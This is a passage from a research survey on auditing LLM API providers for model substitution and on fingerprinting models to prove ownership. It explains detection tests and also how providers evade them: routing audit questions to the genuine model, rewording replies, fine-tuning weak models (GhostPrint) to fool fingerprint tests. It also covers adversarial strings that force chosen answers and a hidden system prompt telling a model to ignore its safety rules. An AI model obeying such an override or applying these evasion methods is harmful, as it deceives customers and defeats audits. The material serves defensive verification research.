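These results describe the services in 2024. A flag does not prove substitution. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, but its replies were also less varied than the reference copy's, which a different sampling setting could explain. Passing does not prove that the weights are unaltered either. Together.ai passed on all four models, but it was one of only two providers that disclosed changes affecting the output, in its case quantisation. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, and the paper states that the company had no part in the research.

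### Finding each reply's percentile

A provider could notice a test that asks the same question ten times and send those prompts to the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, send each prompt only once to the endpoint and 100 times to the reference copy. They take the prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT so that the test looks like ordinary traffic.

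The test reduces each reply to a single number, its log-rank score. At each step of the reply, the verifier uses the reference copy to rank all the tokens by probability and notes the rank of the token in the reply. The score is the average of the logarithms of these ranks. In the earlier example with the capital of France, "Paris" ranks first and scores log 1 = 0, while "blue" ranks fourth and scores log 4 ≈ 1.39. A reply made up of tokens that rank at or near the top has a score close to 0.

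The verifier then finds the percentile of the endpoint's reply among the reference copy's 100 replies to the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If the endpoint runs the same model as the reference copy, its reply is one more draw from the same distribution, so over many prompts the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a different model wrote the replies, they may contain more tokens to which the reference copy assigns low probability, in which case the percentiles will cluster near 1.

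The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the percentiles are from an even spread. With n percentiles sorted from lowest to highest, r_(1) to r_(n), the statistic is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Four replies would ideally have percentiles of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, which give an ω² of about 0.02. If the percentiles are 0.70, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 instead, ω² is about 0.66.

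The ranks in the test's name are those of whole replies among other replies, not of tokens, so the endpoint only has to return text. The reference copy must provide logits for the scoring and run with the same sampling settings as the endpoint. The test therefore works only for models whose weights the verifier can run. Gao and colleagues' test needs only text from both sides, so it can use a developer's own API as the reference copy.

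Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests with a budget of 100 endpoint replies each. They varied the proportion of replies that came from a substitute from 0 to 100% and averaged the power over that range. When the substitutes were 4-bit versions of three small open models, the rank-based test averaged between 0.39 and 0.64, and the MMD test between 0.21 and 0.63. Neither test averaged above 0.16 against 8-bit versions. For two of the three models, the rank-based test averaged 0.049, no better than its 5% false alarm rate. It averaged at least 0.86 when the provider had secretly added a system prompt that told the model to ignore its safety rules.

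The tests mostly agreed on live services. Both flagged Llama 3.2 3B at the providers Nebius and Novita in more than 94% of trials. They disagreed about Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's inference service. The MMD test flagged it every time, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19% of trials. Zhu and colleagues traced the difference to a missing space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position relative to the reference. When they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in only 21% of trials.

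The paper does not evaluate the rank-based test against a provider who knows how it works. Such a provider could route any prompts likely to produce unusual scores to the genuine model, or train the cheaper model to pass the test.

### Diverting only some requests

A provider can also make detection harder by using the substitute for only some requests. If it sends a fraction q of requests to a model with distribution R, the verifier receives replies from the mixture

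Q = (1 − q)P + qR

and the difference from the reference copy is Q − P = q(R − P). Diverting 10% of requests therefore leaves a tenth of the difference that full substitution would produce.

If the provider diverts a fraction q of requests to a substitute model, the number of replies the verifier needs grows as 1/q² as q shrinks. Suppose half of an honest model's replies have percentiles above 0.5, and all of the substitute's do. The proportion above 0.5 is then 0.5 + 0.5q, which is 100% under full substitution and 55% when the provider diverts 10% of requests. With n replies, the standard error of a proportion near one half is about 0.5/√n. For the gap of 0.5q to be twice the standard error, the verifier needs n = 4/q² replies. This is 4 under full substitution, 400 when the provider diverts 10% of requests and 40,000 when it diverts 1%.

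The same rule applies approximately to both tests. Gao and colleagues define the MMD as a squared distance, so it scales with q², while the chance variation in its estimate under the null hypothesis is inversely proportional to the number of replies. Zhu and colleagues prove that their test needs a sample inversely proportional to the Cramér–von Mises distance, which is also a squared quantity. A provider that diverts 10% of requests saves a tenth as much as one that diverts them all, but the verifier has to buy about a hundred times as many replies to catch it.

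In 2025, before the rank-based test appeared, Cai and colleagues found that the classifier of Sun and colleagues, which recognises models from ordinary replies, could not detect quantisation. They also showed that providers could evade text-based tests by using quantised models or by substituting at random. Logprobs gave stronger evidence where the API returned them, but the comparison had to allow for small variations between identical requests.

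### Allowing for honest differences between providers

Sampling settings and penalties can change the replies much more than these small numerical variations do. Providers choose the temperature and may exclude improbable tokens. Some penalise words already in the reply or add a default system prompt. Providers seldom document these choices, and a customer would not normally call them fraud. But a test that compares the endpoint with one reference copy run with one set of settings may flag them all.

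*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single null hypothesis with a composite one. An endpoint passes the test if any configuration on a list of legitimate ones could have produced its replies. Gao and colleagues had done this on a small scale by accepting both 32-bit and 16-bit weights. API-TAIL's list has 16 to 19 configurations, covering different temperatures, limits on improbable tokens, repetition penalties, a default system prompt and several levels of quantisation.

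A longer list of acceptable configurations reduces false alarms, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest provider to evade detection. Mei and colleagues try to avoid this problem by using the different ways that honest settings and substitution affect replies. Changing the temperature or a penalty tends to shift all the replies a little, while partial substitution leaves most replies unchanged and adds a few that the claimed model would have been very unlikely to produce.

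The verifier gives the text of each reply to a local copy of the claimed model and calculates how improbable that model finds it. For a temperature T, the model divides its logits by T before applying softmax. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the resulting probability. Let s_t be the surprisal of the token at position t, H_t the average surprisal of a token drawn from the model at that point, and σ_t² the variance. The score for the whole reply is

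z(T) = Σ_t (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ_t σ_t²)

A typical reply has a score near 0, and a high score means the reply is more surprising than the model's own replies usually are. In the example with the capital of France, the average surprisal at temperature 1 is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.79. The one-word reply "blue" has a surprisal of 3.44, so its score is z = (3.44 − 0.95)/0.79 ≈ 3.2. At temperature 1.5, where improbable words are more common, its score is about 2.4.

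The verifier does not know the endpoint's real temperature, so API-TAIL tries every value from 0.30 to 1.80 in steps of 0.01 and keeps the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This removes most of the shift that honest settings cause. API-TAIL then counts the replies that still score above 3. The provider's penalties or system prompt may not act exactly like a change of temperature, so the method also needs the list of configurations. For each configuration, the verifier simulates 2,000 audits of an honest endpoint and finds the 95th percentile of the count. The threshold is the highest of these percentiles.

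If the scores followed a normal distribution exactly, only about a quarter of honest 200-reply batches would contain any reply scoring above 3. The actual thresholds were between 5 and 8 replies. With a threshold of 7, an endpoint fails if at least 8 of its 200 replies score above 3. A provider diverting 10% of requests would substitute about 20 of those replies, so the test would usually catch it if around half of the 20 scored above 3.

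Mei and colleagues tested the method on 26 endpoints that they classified as honest, 17 serving Qwen3.8-27B and nine serving Gemma-4-31B. They used short replies of up to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature, and longer replies of up to 400 tokens with each provider's default settings. The highest false-alarm rate for any endpoint was 6.9%. This is encouraging, but nobody could inspect the weights on the providers' servers, so Mei and colleagues relied on the providers' descriptions and on a check that the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting.

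To measure power, they mixed replies from real substitute endpoints with replies they generated locally from the claimed model. The table gives the probability of detection when 10% of 200 requests went to the substitute.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short replies | Long replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
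| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. The exceptions all involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. More requests usually increased the power. With 400 requests, the power for the developer's version rose from 0.42 to 0.71 on short replies. On long replies it never exceeded 0.07, even when the substitute answered a quarter of the requests. The same release from another provider was much easier to detect, so the result depends on both the substitute model and how its host serves it.

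Mei and colleagues also gave their own versions of the MMD and rank-based tests the same list of honest configurations. On short replies, both tests had zero power against 10% substitution by the main substitute for each claimed model, because thresholds high enough to avoid flagging honest temperatures and penalties were too high to catch the substitute. The earlier results came from tests that held the sampling settings fixed, so a customer who doesn't know the provider's settings should not expect the power reported in those papers.

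API-TAIL depends on its list in the same way. When Mei and colleagues removed the penalties from the list, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 26.9% of audits with short replies. Even with the full list, an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. Quantisation is also on the list, so API-TAIL deliberately tolerates some quantised copies. A customer whose contract specifies full precision would need a different list and probably a more sensitive test.

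An audit of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. Like the rank-based test, the audit requires the claimed model's weights. The top 20 logprobs that some APIs return would be a poor replacement for the weights, because many of the surprising tokens rank lower. When Mei and colleagues restricted the scoring to the top 20, the test's power against the previous Qwen release from another provider fell from 0.69 to 0.08 on long replies.

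### Detecting changes over time

A verifier without a reference copy can still compare an endpoint's replies with its earlier ones. This can reveal a change, but not whether the provider served the advertised model in the first place. Such changes can be accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the replies to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak, and went undetected for weeks. By the 1/q² rule, a test of ordinary replies would need roughly 39 times as many replies to detect a fault at that rate as to detect one affecting every request.

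Frequent monitoring has to be cheap. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the logprobs of the most probable tokens. The logprobs fluctuate because the server processes requests in batches with other customers' and may send them to different graphics processors. The method therefore repeats the request, for example ten times, and averages the logprob of each token. Its statistic is the average absolute difference between the old and new values:

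S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

where ā_i and b̄_i are the old and new averages for token i, and n is the number of tokens. A permutation test, as in Model Equality Testing, gives the p-value.

Logprob tracking detected much smaller changes than the MMD test did. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small models by fine-tuning them, removing weights or adding noise. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It also reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, whereas the MMD test needed about half the weights to be removed. Hourly monitoring for a year would cost about $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found likely changes at several providers, including nine across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The main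 obstacle is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned logprobs.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, achieved similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where the model's two most likely next tokens are almost tied. Suppose that both tokens have a logit of 3, and a small update changes the logits to 3.01 and 2.99. At temperature 1, the probability of the leading token rises only from 50% to 50.5%. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 88%, because dividing the logits by the temperature makes the gap between them a hundred times larger. If the logits had started at 3 and 2, the same update would have had no visible effect at this low temperature, because the model would have chosen the leading token practically every time both before and after.

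The paper proves a general version of this result. As the temperature approaches zero, the signal-to-noise ratio for a small change in the weights goes to infinity if two or more tokens are exactly tied as the most likely, except for a few directions of change, and goes to zero if a single token is most likely. A verifier can find border inputs without knowing anything about the weights by sending random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints in the study. Later, the verifier samples the same prompts again and checks whether the mixture of answers has changed.

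Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers and found border inputs for most of them. They estimate that it costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that use only text. The method is so sensitive that new graphics processors or an updated software library can shift a near-tie just as a new model can, so a verifier who detects a change still has to find out what caused it.

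## When a cheaper model is trained to pass the test

Most of the error rates given so far come from endpoints whose providers weren't trying to pass the test. The easiest way for a provider to prepare for an audit is to recognise the verifier's questions and send them to the genuine model. With more effort, the provider can rewrite a cheaper model's replies before returning them, or fine-tune the cheaper model until it answers the test questions much as the advertised model would.

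### Recognising audit questions

In an audit, the verifier examines a few hundred replies and assumes that the provider handles all other requests in the same way. Cai and colleagues describe a provider who breaks this assumption by comparing each incoming prompt with known benchmark and identity questions, then sending matches to the genuine model and all other prompts to a cheaper one. Even a perfectly accurate test of the replies cannot detect this, because the replies that the verifier receives do come from the advertised model. Audit questions are a tiny share of the provider's traffic, so answering them with the genuine model barely reduces the money it saves.

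Providers may be able to recognise Bruckner's one-word questions, although Bruckner expects them to escape notice because a request for a random colour looks harmless and the verifier can scatter such requests among ordinary ones. In *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026), a simple word-frequency classifier trained on examples of several kinds of audit question recognised 98% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of real users' requests. The questions included coin flips and random numbers, much like Bruckner's, but Tian did not test Bruckner's own set. A provider that sent every flagged request to the genuine model would lose only about 1% of its savings. Fill-in-the-blank questions about obscure facts were harder to spot. The classifier caught none of them without training examples, and 40% after training on one example.

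The source of the questions also matters for coding agents. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) audit such agents by giving them programming tasks. They trained a classifier on ten leaked audits and set its threshold so that it mistook 1% of ordinary sessions for audits. It recognised at least 99.6% of the audits that used specially written tasks, but at most 1.1% of those that used real bug reports from the same software projects as other users' requests, which is about what guessing would achieve. A customer could make its own audits similarly hard to recognise by drawing the questions from its past requests.

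A provider can also save money by switching models partway through a conversation, which doesn't require recognising any questions. Tian studied resellers who send the first four turns to the genuine model and the rest to a substitute. Later turns cost more because the customer's software resends the whole conversation with every request, so the switch cut the bill for eight-turn conversations by 52–61%. It also made the substitute harder to detect, because the substitute imitated the style of the earlier replies without any training. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was substituted for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a text classifier detected it in 97% of cases if DeepSeek had written every reply, but in only 72% after a switch. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model from the same company as Sonnet, detection fell from 87% to 54%.

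Random-number questions still exposed the substitutes after a switch, but a provider can easily recognise such questions. Tian therefore proposes LINEUP, which uses the conversation itself as the test. At each turn, the verifier sends the same conversation to the official model several times. It then ranks the endpoint's reply among the official ones by how closely each resembles the claimed model's writing. With four official replies at each of four turns, LINEUP detected 81% of the substituted conversations and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the honest ones. The official replies cost about $0.45 per audit for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

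### Rewriting the replies

Tests based on wording rely on the verifier seeing the model's own words. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025), in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*, describe a defence in which a second model rewords each reply before the user sees it. This has a legitimate use, since a chatbot's operator may want to hide from attackers which model it runs.

Kurian and colleagues tested this on nine small open models that LLMmap had identified in 90–100% of runs. After the rewording, LLMmap identified them in 5–45% of runs, depending on the model. The best of seven rewriting instructions reduced the average identification rate to 24.4%, and in a further 17.2% of runs LLMmap named the model that had done the rewriting. The average similarity between the original and reworded replies was about 0.96, on a scale where 1 means an embedding model treats the texts as equivalent.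 This suggests the general meaning survived, but it doesn't show that the answers stayed correct, because changing one digit in a calculation would barely affect the similarity.

Rewriting replies is much less useful to a dishonest provider than as a privacy defence, because the provider needs the replies to resemble those of one particular model, not just to hide which model wrote them. In *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) had Google's Gemma 2B rewrite its own replies in a more expert style to pass them off as those of the larger Gemma 7B. The proportion that LLMmap attributed to Gemma 7B rose only from 12% to 20%. With Sun and colleagues' classifier, which recognises models from ordinary replies, the proportion fell from 7.2% to 0.7%.

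When Microsoft's Phi-3-mini was given five replies from the stronger Phi-3-medium as examples, it passed as Phi-3-medium in 70.5% of its replies on the classifier of ordinary replies, but never on LLMmap.

### Why a narrow test is easier to pass

Zhang and colleagues' own method, GhostPrint, fine-tunes the weak model on the strong model's replies to questions like those in the test. This removes the weak model's distinctive patterns of answering, which fingerprinting relies on to detect a substitute. Zhang and colleagues assume that the provider knows how the test works and where its questions come from, but not which ones the verifier will ask. This is reasonable, since people are unlikely to trust an audit whose method is secret.

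To keep the cost down, GhostPrint leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to some of the model's layers. Zhang and colleagues analyse one layer at a time. Let W be the layer's weight matrix in the strong model and W′ the corresponding matrix in the weak one, so that an input vector x produces Wx or W′x. The correction is a matrix product AB of rank at most r, which means that it can change the output in at most r independent directions. If R = W − W′ is the difference between the two models, the error that remains is

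Wx − (W′ + AB)x = (R − AB)x

The smallest achievable error depends on the singular values of R, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how strongly R stretches its inputs along successive perpendicular directions. The best correction of rank r cancels the r largest, leaving an error of σ_{r+1}(R) on the worst input of length 1. This error is greater than zero whenever R has a rank above r, so a correction of rank r cannot imitate such a layer perfectly on every input.

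For example, let W = diag(2, 1), the matrix that doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. Let W′ = diag(1, 0), which leaves the first coordinate unchanged and deletes the second. The difference R is diag(1, 1). The rank-one correction AB = diag(1, 0) turns W′ into diag(2, 0). For the input (3, 4), the outputs are:

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| Strong model | (6, 4) |
| Weak model | (3, 0) |
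| Weak model with the correction | (6, 0) |

An auditor who sees only the first coordinate gets 6 from both the strong model and the imitator, and their first coordinates match on every other input too. An auditor who sees both coordinates would notice that the 4 is missing. No other rank-one correction would fix this, because every rank-one matrix of this size sends some nonzero input to zero, which leaves the full difference between the models visible on that input.

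More generally, suppose the auditor uses a weak classifier that first multiplies the layer's output by a matrix Cᵀ. The smallest achievable worst-case error after this multiplication is exactly σ_{r+1}(CᵀR). In the example, C = diag(1, 0), so CᵀR is also diag(1, 0) and its second singular value is zero. If C has rank r or less, this error can always be reduced to zero, because the classifier depends on no more directions of the output than the correction can fix.

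A narrow set of questions helps the imitator even if the auditor sees the whole output. Suppose that the inputs vary mostly in the first coordinate, with an average square of 1, and very little in the second, with an average square of 0.01. The uncorrected weak layer has an average squared error of 1.01, and the correction reduces it to 0.01. In general, Zhang and colleagues prove that the best correction has an average squared error of at most

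σ₁(R)² × (λ_{r+1} + λ_{r+2} + …)

where λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … are the amounts by which the inputs vary along successive perpendicular directions. If the questions are all alike, most of the variation lies in the first few directions and little remains in the sum.

These theorems apply to single linear layers, but a language model has many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so an error in one layer may shrink or grow before it reaches the output. The impossibility result therefore does not prove that two whole models must give noticeably different answers, and the other theorems do not guarantee that training will find a good correction for the whole network. Zhang and colleagues also do not show that real classifiers are weak enough for perfect imitation. The corrections in their experiments had rank 16, while LLMmap summarises each question and answer in 384 numbers. The theory is a reason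 to expect narrow tests to be easier to pass, but only experiments can measure how much easier.

### How well the imitation worked

Zhang and colleagues tried GhostPrint on three pairs of models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They tested the imitators on questions left out of the fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each test accepted the model as the larger one. "Ordinary replies" is the classifier of Sun and colleagues, retrained to choose between the two models in each pair.

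| Weak model posing as strong | Test | Before fine-tuning | After | Genuine strong model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as 7B | LLMmap | 12.0 | 95.0 | 92.0 |
| | Ordinary replies | 7.2 | 58.5 | 98.8 |
| | Model Equality Testing | 6.7 | 23.3 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | LLMmap | 4.0 | 76.0 | 81.0 |
| | Ordinary replies | 7.4 | 71.3 | 98.6 |
| | Model Equality Testing | 33.3 | 40.0 | 96.7 |
| Phi-3-mini as medium | LLMmap | 6.0 | 80.0 | 91.0 |
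| | Ordinary replies | 28.8 | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| | Model Equality Testing | 43.3 | 60.0 | 96.7 |

The results for LLMmap are the most serious. It accepted the fine-tuned Gemma 2B slightly more often than the real Gemma 7B, so a verifier could not solve the problem by asking more questions of the same kind. This fits the theory, because LLMmap's questions are much more similar to each other than the everyday requests in the other two tests are. The version of Gemma that reached 95% learned only from the text of the larger model's replies, which a provider could collect from an official API without access to the weights or logprobs.

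The classifier of ordinary replies did better than the table suggests, because each trial used a single reply. If a verifier collected 20 replies, the classifier would attribute about 20 of them to Gemma 7B if the endpoint served the genuine model and about 12 if it served the imitator, which is an easy difference to see. The difference would be harder to see for Phi-3, because the classifier recognised the genuine Phi-3-medium in only 77.2% of replies.

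The evidence on Model Equality Testing, the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, is weak. Zhang and colleagues gave it one prompt with ten replies, whereas Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts. The reduced test was so insensitive that it accepted the unmodified Phi-3-mini 43.3% of the time. Each figure comes from 30 trials, so Gemma's acceptances rose from two to seven, which could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues state that the test rejected every imitator when given 50 prompts and 20 replies to each. However, they also report a version of Phi-3 with an average p-value of 0.086, which the test would not reject at the 5% level.

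The "After" column also makes the attack look more effective than it is. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six versions of each weak model and reported the best result for each test, so the figures for one pair can come from different versions. The Gemma version that scored 95% on LLMmap passed the classifier of ordinary replies only 31.2% of the time. When they combined the corrections for all three tests in one model, the Gemma version scored 86.0%, 54.8% and 16.7%. If the outcomes were independent, it would pass all three tests about 8% of the time.

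Imitating a model from another family was much harder on LLMmap. Gemma 2B never passed as Qwen2 7B, and Qwen2 1.5B passed as Gemma 7B in 6% of trials. The same pairs fooled the classifier of ordinary replies in 95.2% and 96.7% of trials, more often than any pair within a family. That classifier had to choose between only two models with very different styles, so copying a few obvious habits may have been enough.

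All these models date from 2024, and the largest has 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues did not try to make a small model pass as a current flagship, and the gap in ability between those two is likely to be wider. Their results show that a published test can fail when a provider has prepared for it, but they are weak evidence of how often it would fail with today's commercial models.

### Broader and less predictable tests

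Drawing new questions for each audit protects against a provider who keeps a list of old ones, but not against GhostPrint if the new questions come from the same source, since the imitators in the experiments had not seen the test questions either. Using a different kind of question helps more. The Gemma versions fine-tuned on everyday requests passed LLMmap in only 19–28% of trials. But imitation sometimes carried over from one test to another. A version of Qwen2 fine-tuned on LLMmap's questions also had the best result on ordinary replies.

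The verifier can also publish the method but keep the questions or the exact scoring formula secret. In one of Tian's experiments, a provider who knew the formula generated eight replies with the substitute and returned the one that looked most like the claimed model's. This reduced LINEUP's detection rate from 90% to 78%. When Tian scored the same replies by the probability the claimed model assigned to them, LINEUP still detected 95% of the substituted conversations. The attack also made the provider pay for eight replies instead of one. Having a small model rewrite the replies in the claimed model's style was less effective than choosing among eight.

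Information about the scoring method seems to have helped GhostPrint less than information about the questions. Zhang and colleagues used a copy of the verifier's classifier to pick out the weak model's most convincing replies, which made up half of the fine-tuning data. This raised the acceptance rate by only 4 to 7 percentage points on the classifier that judges ordinary replies.

Stronger tests can wrongly flag honest providers. A verifier might hide random-number questions inside long conversations to make them less conspicuous, but a model's answers also depend on the earlier conversation. When Tian compared such answers with reference answers from new conversations, the test flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 28% of long conversations and the genuine Gemma 27B in all of them. The reference answers therefore have to come from similar conversations.

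Lu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues also flagged every audit of an honest Qwen3.5-27B service that had switched off the model's reasoning. CertClaim avoids this with a list of permitted configurations, as API-TAIL does. It rejects the claim only if no single configuration explains both the agent's behaviour and the answers to separate test questions. Using both kinds of evidence makes evasion harder but does not rule it out. When the provider recognised half of the separate questions and sent them to the genuine model, CertClaim's detection rate for a 4-bit copy fell from 100% to 15%. The main evasion experiments cover changes in routing and settings, so they do not show how CertClaim would fare against a model fine-tuned to pass it.

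### Does full imitation amount to running the model?

Bruckner argues that imitating a model on arbitrary prompts amounts to running it, and the argument is convincing within its scope. The provider might still save money by finding a cheaper way to compute the same answers, but the customer would have no complaint about quality.

In GhostPrint, the fine-tuned Gemma 2B learned to answer one kind of question like Gemma 7B without becoming any more capable. It passed LLMmap as often as Gemma 7B did, but it scored 38.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, compared with 37.9% before fine-tuning and 58.7% for the larger model. This result is evidence against a stronger claim Bruckner makes elsewhere, that imitating a model closely on his family of test questions already comes close to running it.

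Nobody has reported using GhostPrint against Bruckner's test, but one-word answers look easier to imitate than LLMmap's full replies. His fingerprint consists of 40 sets of answer frequencies, and the median set is only as unpredictable as a fair coin flip. A provider who recognised the tasks could draw answers from a stored table of the genuine model's frequencies, without running any model. Rephrasing the tasks would make them harder to recognise, but there would still be little to copy.

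### Checking the model's abilities

The low MMLU score suggests that the verifier should test directly for the ability the customer is paying for, by giving the endpoint difficult questions with known answers and comparing its score with the reference copy's. To pass honestly, the weak model would have to get better at the tasks, which is much harder than copying a style. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, would have exposed Gemma 2B's disguise, since Gemma 2B scored 8.7% on it and Gemma 7B scored 49.6%.

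The number of questions needed to detect an imitator depends on the gap in ability between it and the genuine model. If the gap in scores must be twice the standard error, as in the earlier criterion for partial substitution, an MMLU-style test would need about 23 questions for the Gemma imitator and about 96 for Phi-3, where the scores were 69.7% and 78.1%. Tests of this size would catch the imitator only about half the time, so a real audit should use more questions. If only a fraction q of requests went to the imitator, the number would again rise in proportion to 1/q².

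The questions must also be new. MMLU and GSM8K are public, so a provider can recognise their questions and send them to the genuine model, as Cai and colleagues warn. Writing fresh questions of similar difficulty takes expert time, and the verifier can use each set only until the provider learns to recognise it.

A capability check is also a poor way to identify a model, because a different model of equal strength would pass, as would a quantised copy that had lost only a little accuracy. The check can protect a customer from a much weaker model, but a customer who needs one exact model, such as a researcher trying to reproduce a result, would still need a fingerprint.

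## Secret question-and-answer fingerprints and false claims of ownership

To check whether a service is running a leaked model, the model's owner can ask it secret questions that the model answers in unusual ways. The test needs only the service's text replies, and ten or twenty questions can be enough. The owner can plant the unusual answers before release or look for ones the model already gives.

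### Training secret answers into a model

Instructional fingerprinting, an early method of this kind, dates from 2024. As Nasery, Contente and colleagues describe it, the secret question asks the model to decrypt a message and says in capital letters that this is a fingerprint message. The owner trains the model to reply with a secret word, and to call any other string a random message so that it doesn't reveal the fingerprint by accident. A verifier can check for the whole expected sentence or, more leniently, for only the secret word.

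These fingerprints survive ordinary fine-tuning well. In *DNF*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a fingerprinted Mistral model on two collections of instructions, and it still gave the secret answer every time. Changing the system prompt did more damage. In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) told a fingerprinted Llama 3 model to be courteous, and the probability of the expected answer fell below 4%.

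A host can easily recognise a question about decrypting a fingerprint message. Ordinary questions blend in better, but the owner must choose their answers more carefully. If the secret answer to a question about Germany's official language were "bicycle", training would have to push the model far from its normal behaviour, which tends to make it worse at other tasks. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) instead choose a sensible but uncommon answer, such as "Deutsch" instead of "German". The owner ranks the possible next tokens, sets aside the most probable ones until they account for at least 80% of the probability, and picks one of the next three at random. In the earlier example about the capital of France, "Paris" and "the" have a combined probability of 0.88, so the secret answer would be "Lyon" or "blue".

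To limit the damage further, the owner repeatedly moves the weights partway back towards their original values during training, and mixes in text generated by the original model. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues planted 1,024 pairs in Llama 3.1 8B this way and then fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions. The model still gave 77% of the secret answers, compared with 8.9% when the answers were random words. With 8,192 pairs, it still gave more than 60%. They could plant 24,576 pairs without a large drop in benchmark scores, whereas planting more than 256 pairs with random answers to ordinary questions did serious damage.

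An owner needs many pairs because each may work only once. To prove ownership in public, the owner has to reveal the question, and other hosts can then block it. A large number also compensates for the answers that fine-tuning erases. Suppose that an unrelated model gives each secret answer with a probability of at most 1/k, where k is the number of tokens from which the owner picked. The probability that it matches at least m of M answers is then at most

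exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With k = 3, if a suspect model matches 12 of 20 answers, the upper bound on the probability of a chance match is about 0.06, which is too weak for an accusation. If it matches 60 of 100, the bound is less than one in a million. The actual probability is probably much lower, because the original model assigned the secret answers an average probability of only 1.4%.

An owner who licenses a model to several companies can plant different secret questions in each copy to find out which company leaked the model. The companies could defeat this by comparing their copies' answers and withholding any that differ. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues therefore plant each question in a random subset of the copies, so that some questions are common to all the colluders. For every secret answer that the suspect model gives, the owner awards a point to each copy that contains that answer,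 and accuses the holder of the copy with the most points. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluding companies, this method nearly always identified one of the three if the owner used more than 2,048 questions in total, or about 500 per copy.

### Finding unusual answers in an unmodified model

An owner who planted nothing before release can search for prompts to which the model already gives an unusual answer. TRAP and ProFLingo, both published in 2024, repeatedly alter a short string of tokens to make a chosen answer more probable. TRAP adds the string to a request for a random number so that the model returns a number the owner has chosen, such as 314. ProFLingo puts the string before a general-knowledge question to produce a wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. The owner keeps the strings and target answers secret, and the verifier checks whether the suspect model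 gives the target answer. The search requires the protected model's weights, but the verifier can test the suspect using only its text output.

*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that TRAP's strings are so specific to one model that they often fail on fine-tuned versions, and that small changes in wording can defeat ProFLingo's text matching. Its method, TCF, uses multiple-choice questions, so the answer is a single letter. For example, if the protected model normally answers B and gives D a very low probability, the owner searches for a string that makes the model answer D and keeps the resulting prompt secret. The suspect model's score is the proportion of 20 such prompts that it answers with the target letter.

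The owner keeps a prompt only if the string changes the answer decisively. If the target letter has probability p₀ without the string and p₁ with it, the margin is

Γ = min{log(p₁/(1 − p₁)), −log(p₀/(1 − p₀))}

A string that raises the probability from 2% to 95% gives terms of 2.9 and 3.9, so the margin is 2.9, the smaller of the two. A larger margin lets the fingerprint tolerate more weakening from fine-tuning. Wu, Bai and colleagues prove that derived models score higher on average than unrelated ones if twice the margin is greater than the sum of two quantities, both measured in log-odds. One is how much fine-tuning weakens the target answer. The other is how much more an unrelated model favours that answer when given the string than the protected model did without it.

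A margin above 3.48 was sufficient for values large enough to cover 90% of the measured cases. This margin corresponds to raising the probability from below 3% to above 97%. The proof gives no guarantee about an unknown suspect model, because the verifier cannot measure either quantity for it. The strongest strings also began to affect unrelated models, so the owner should stop the search once the margin is large enough.

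The table gives average scores from one set of tests.

| Protected model | Its own score | Derived models | Unrelated models |
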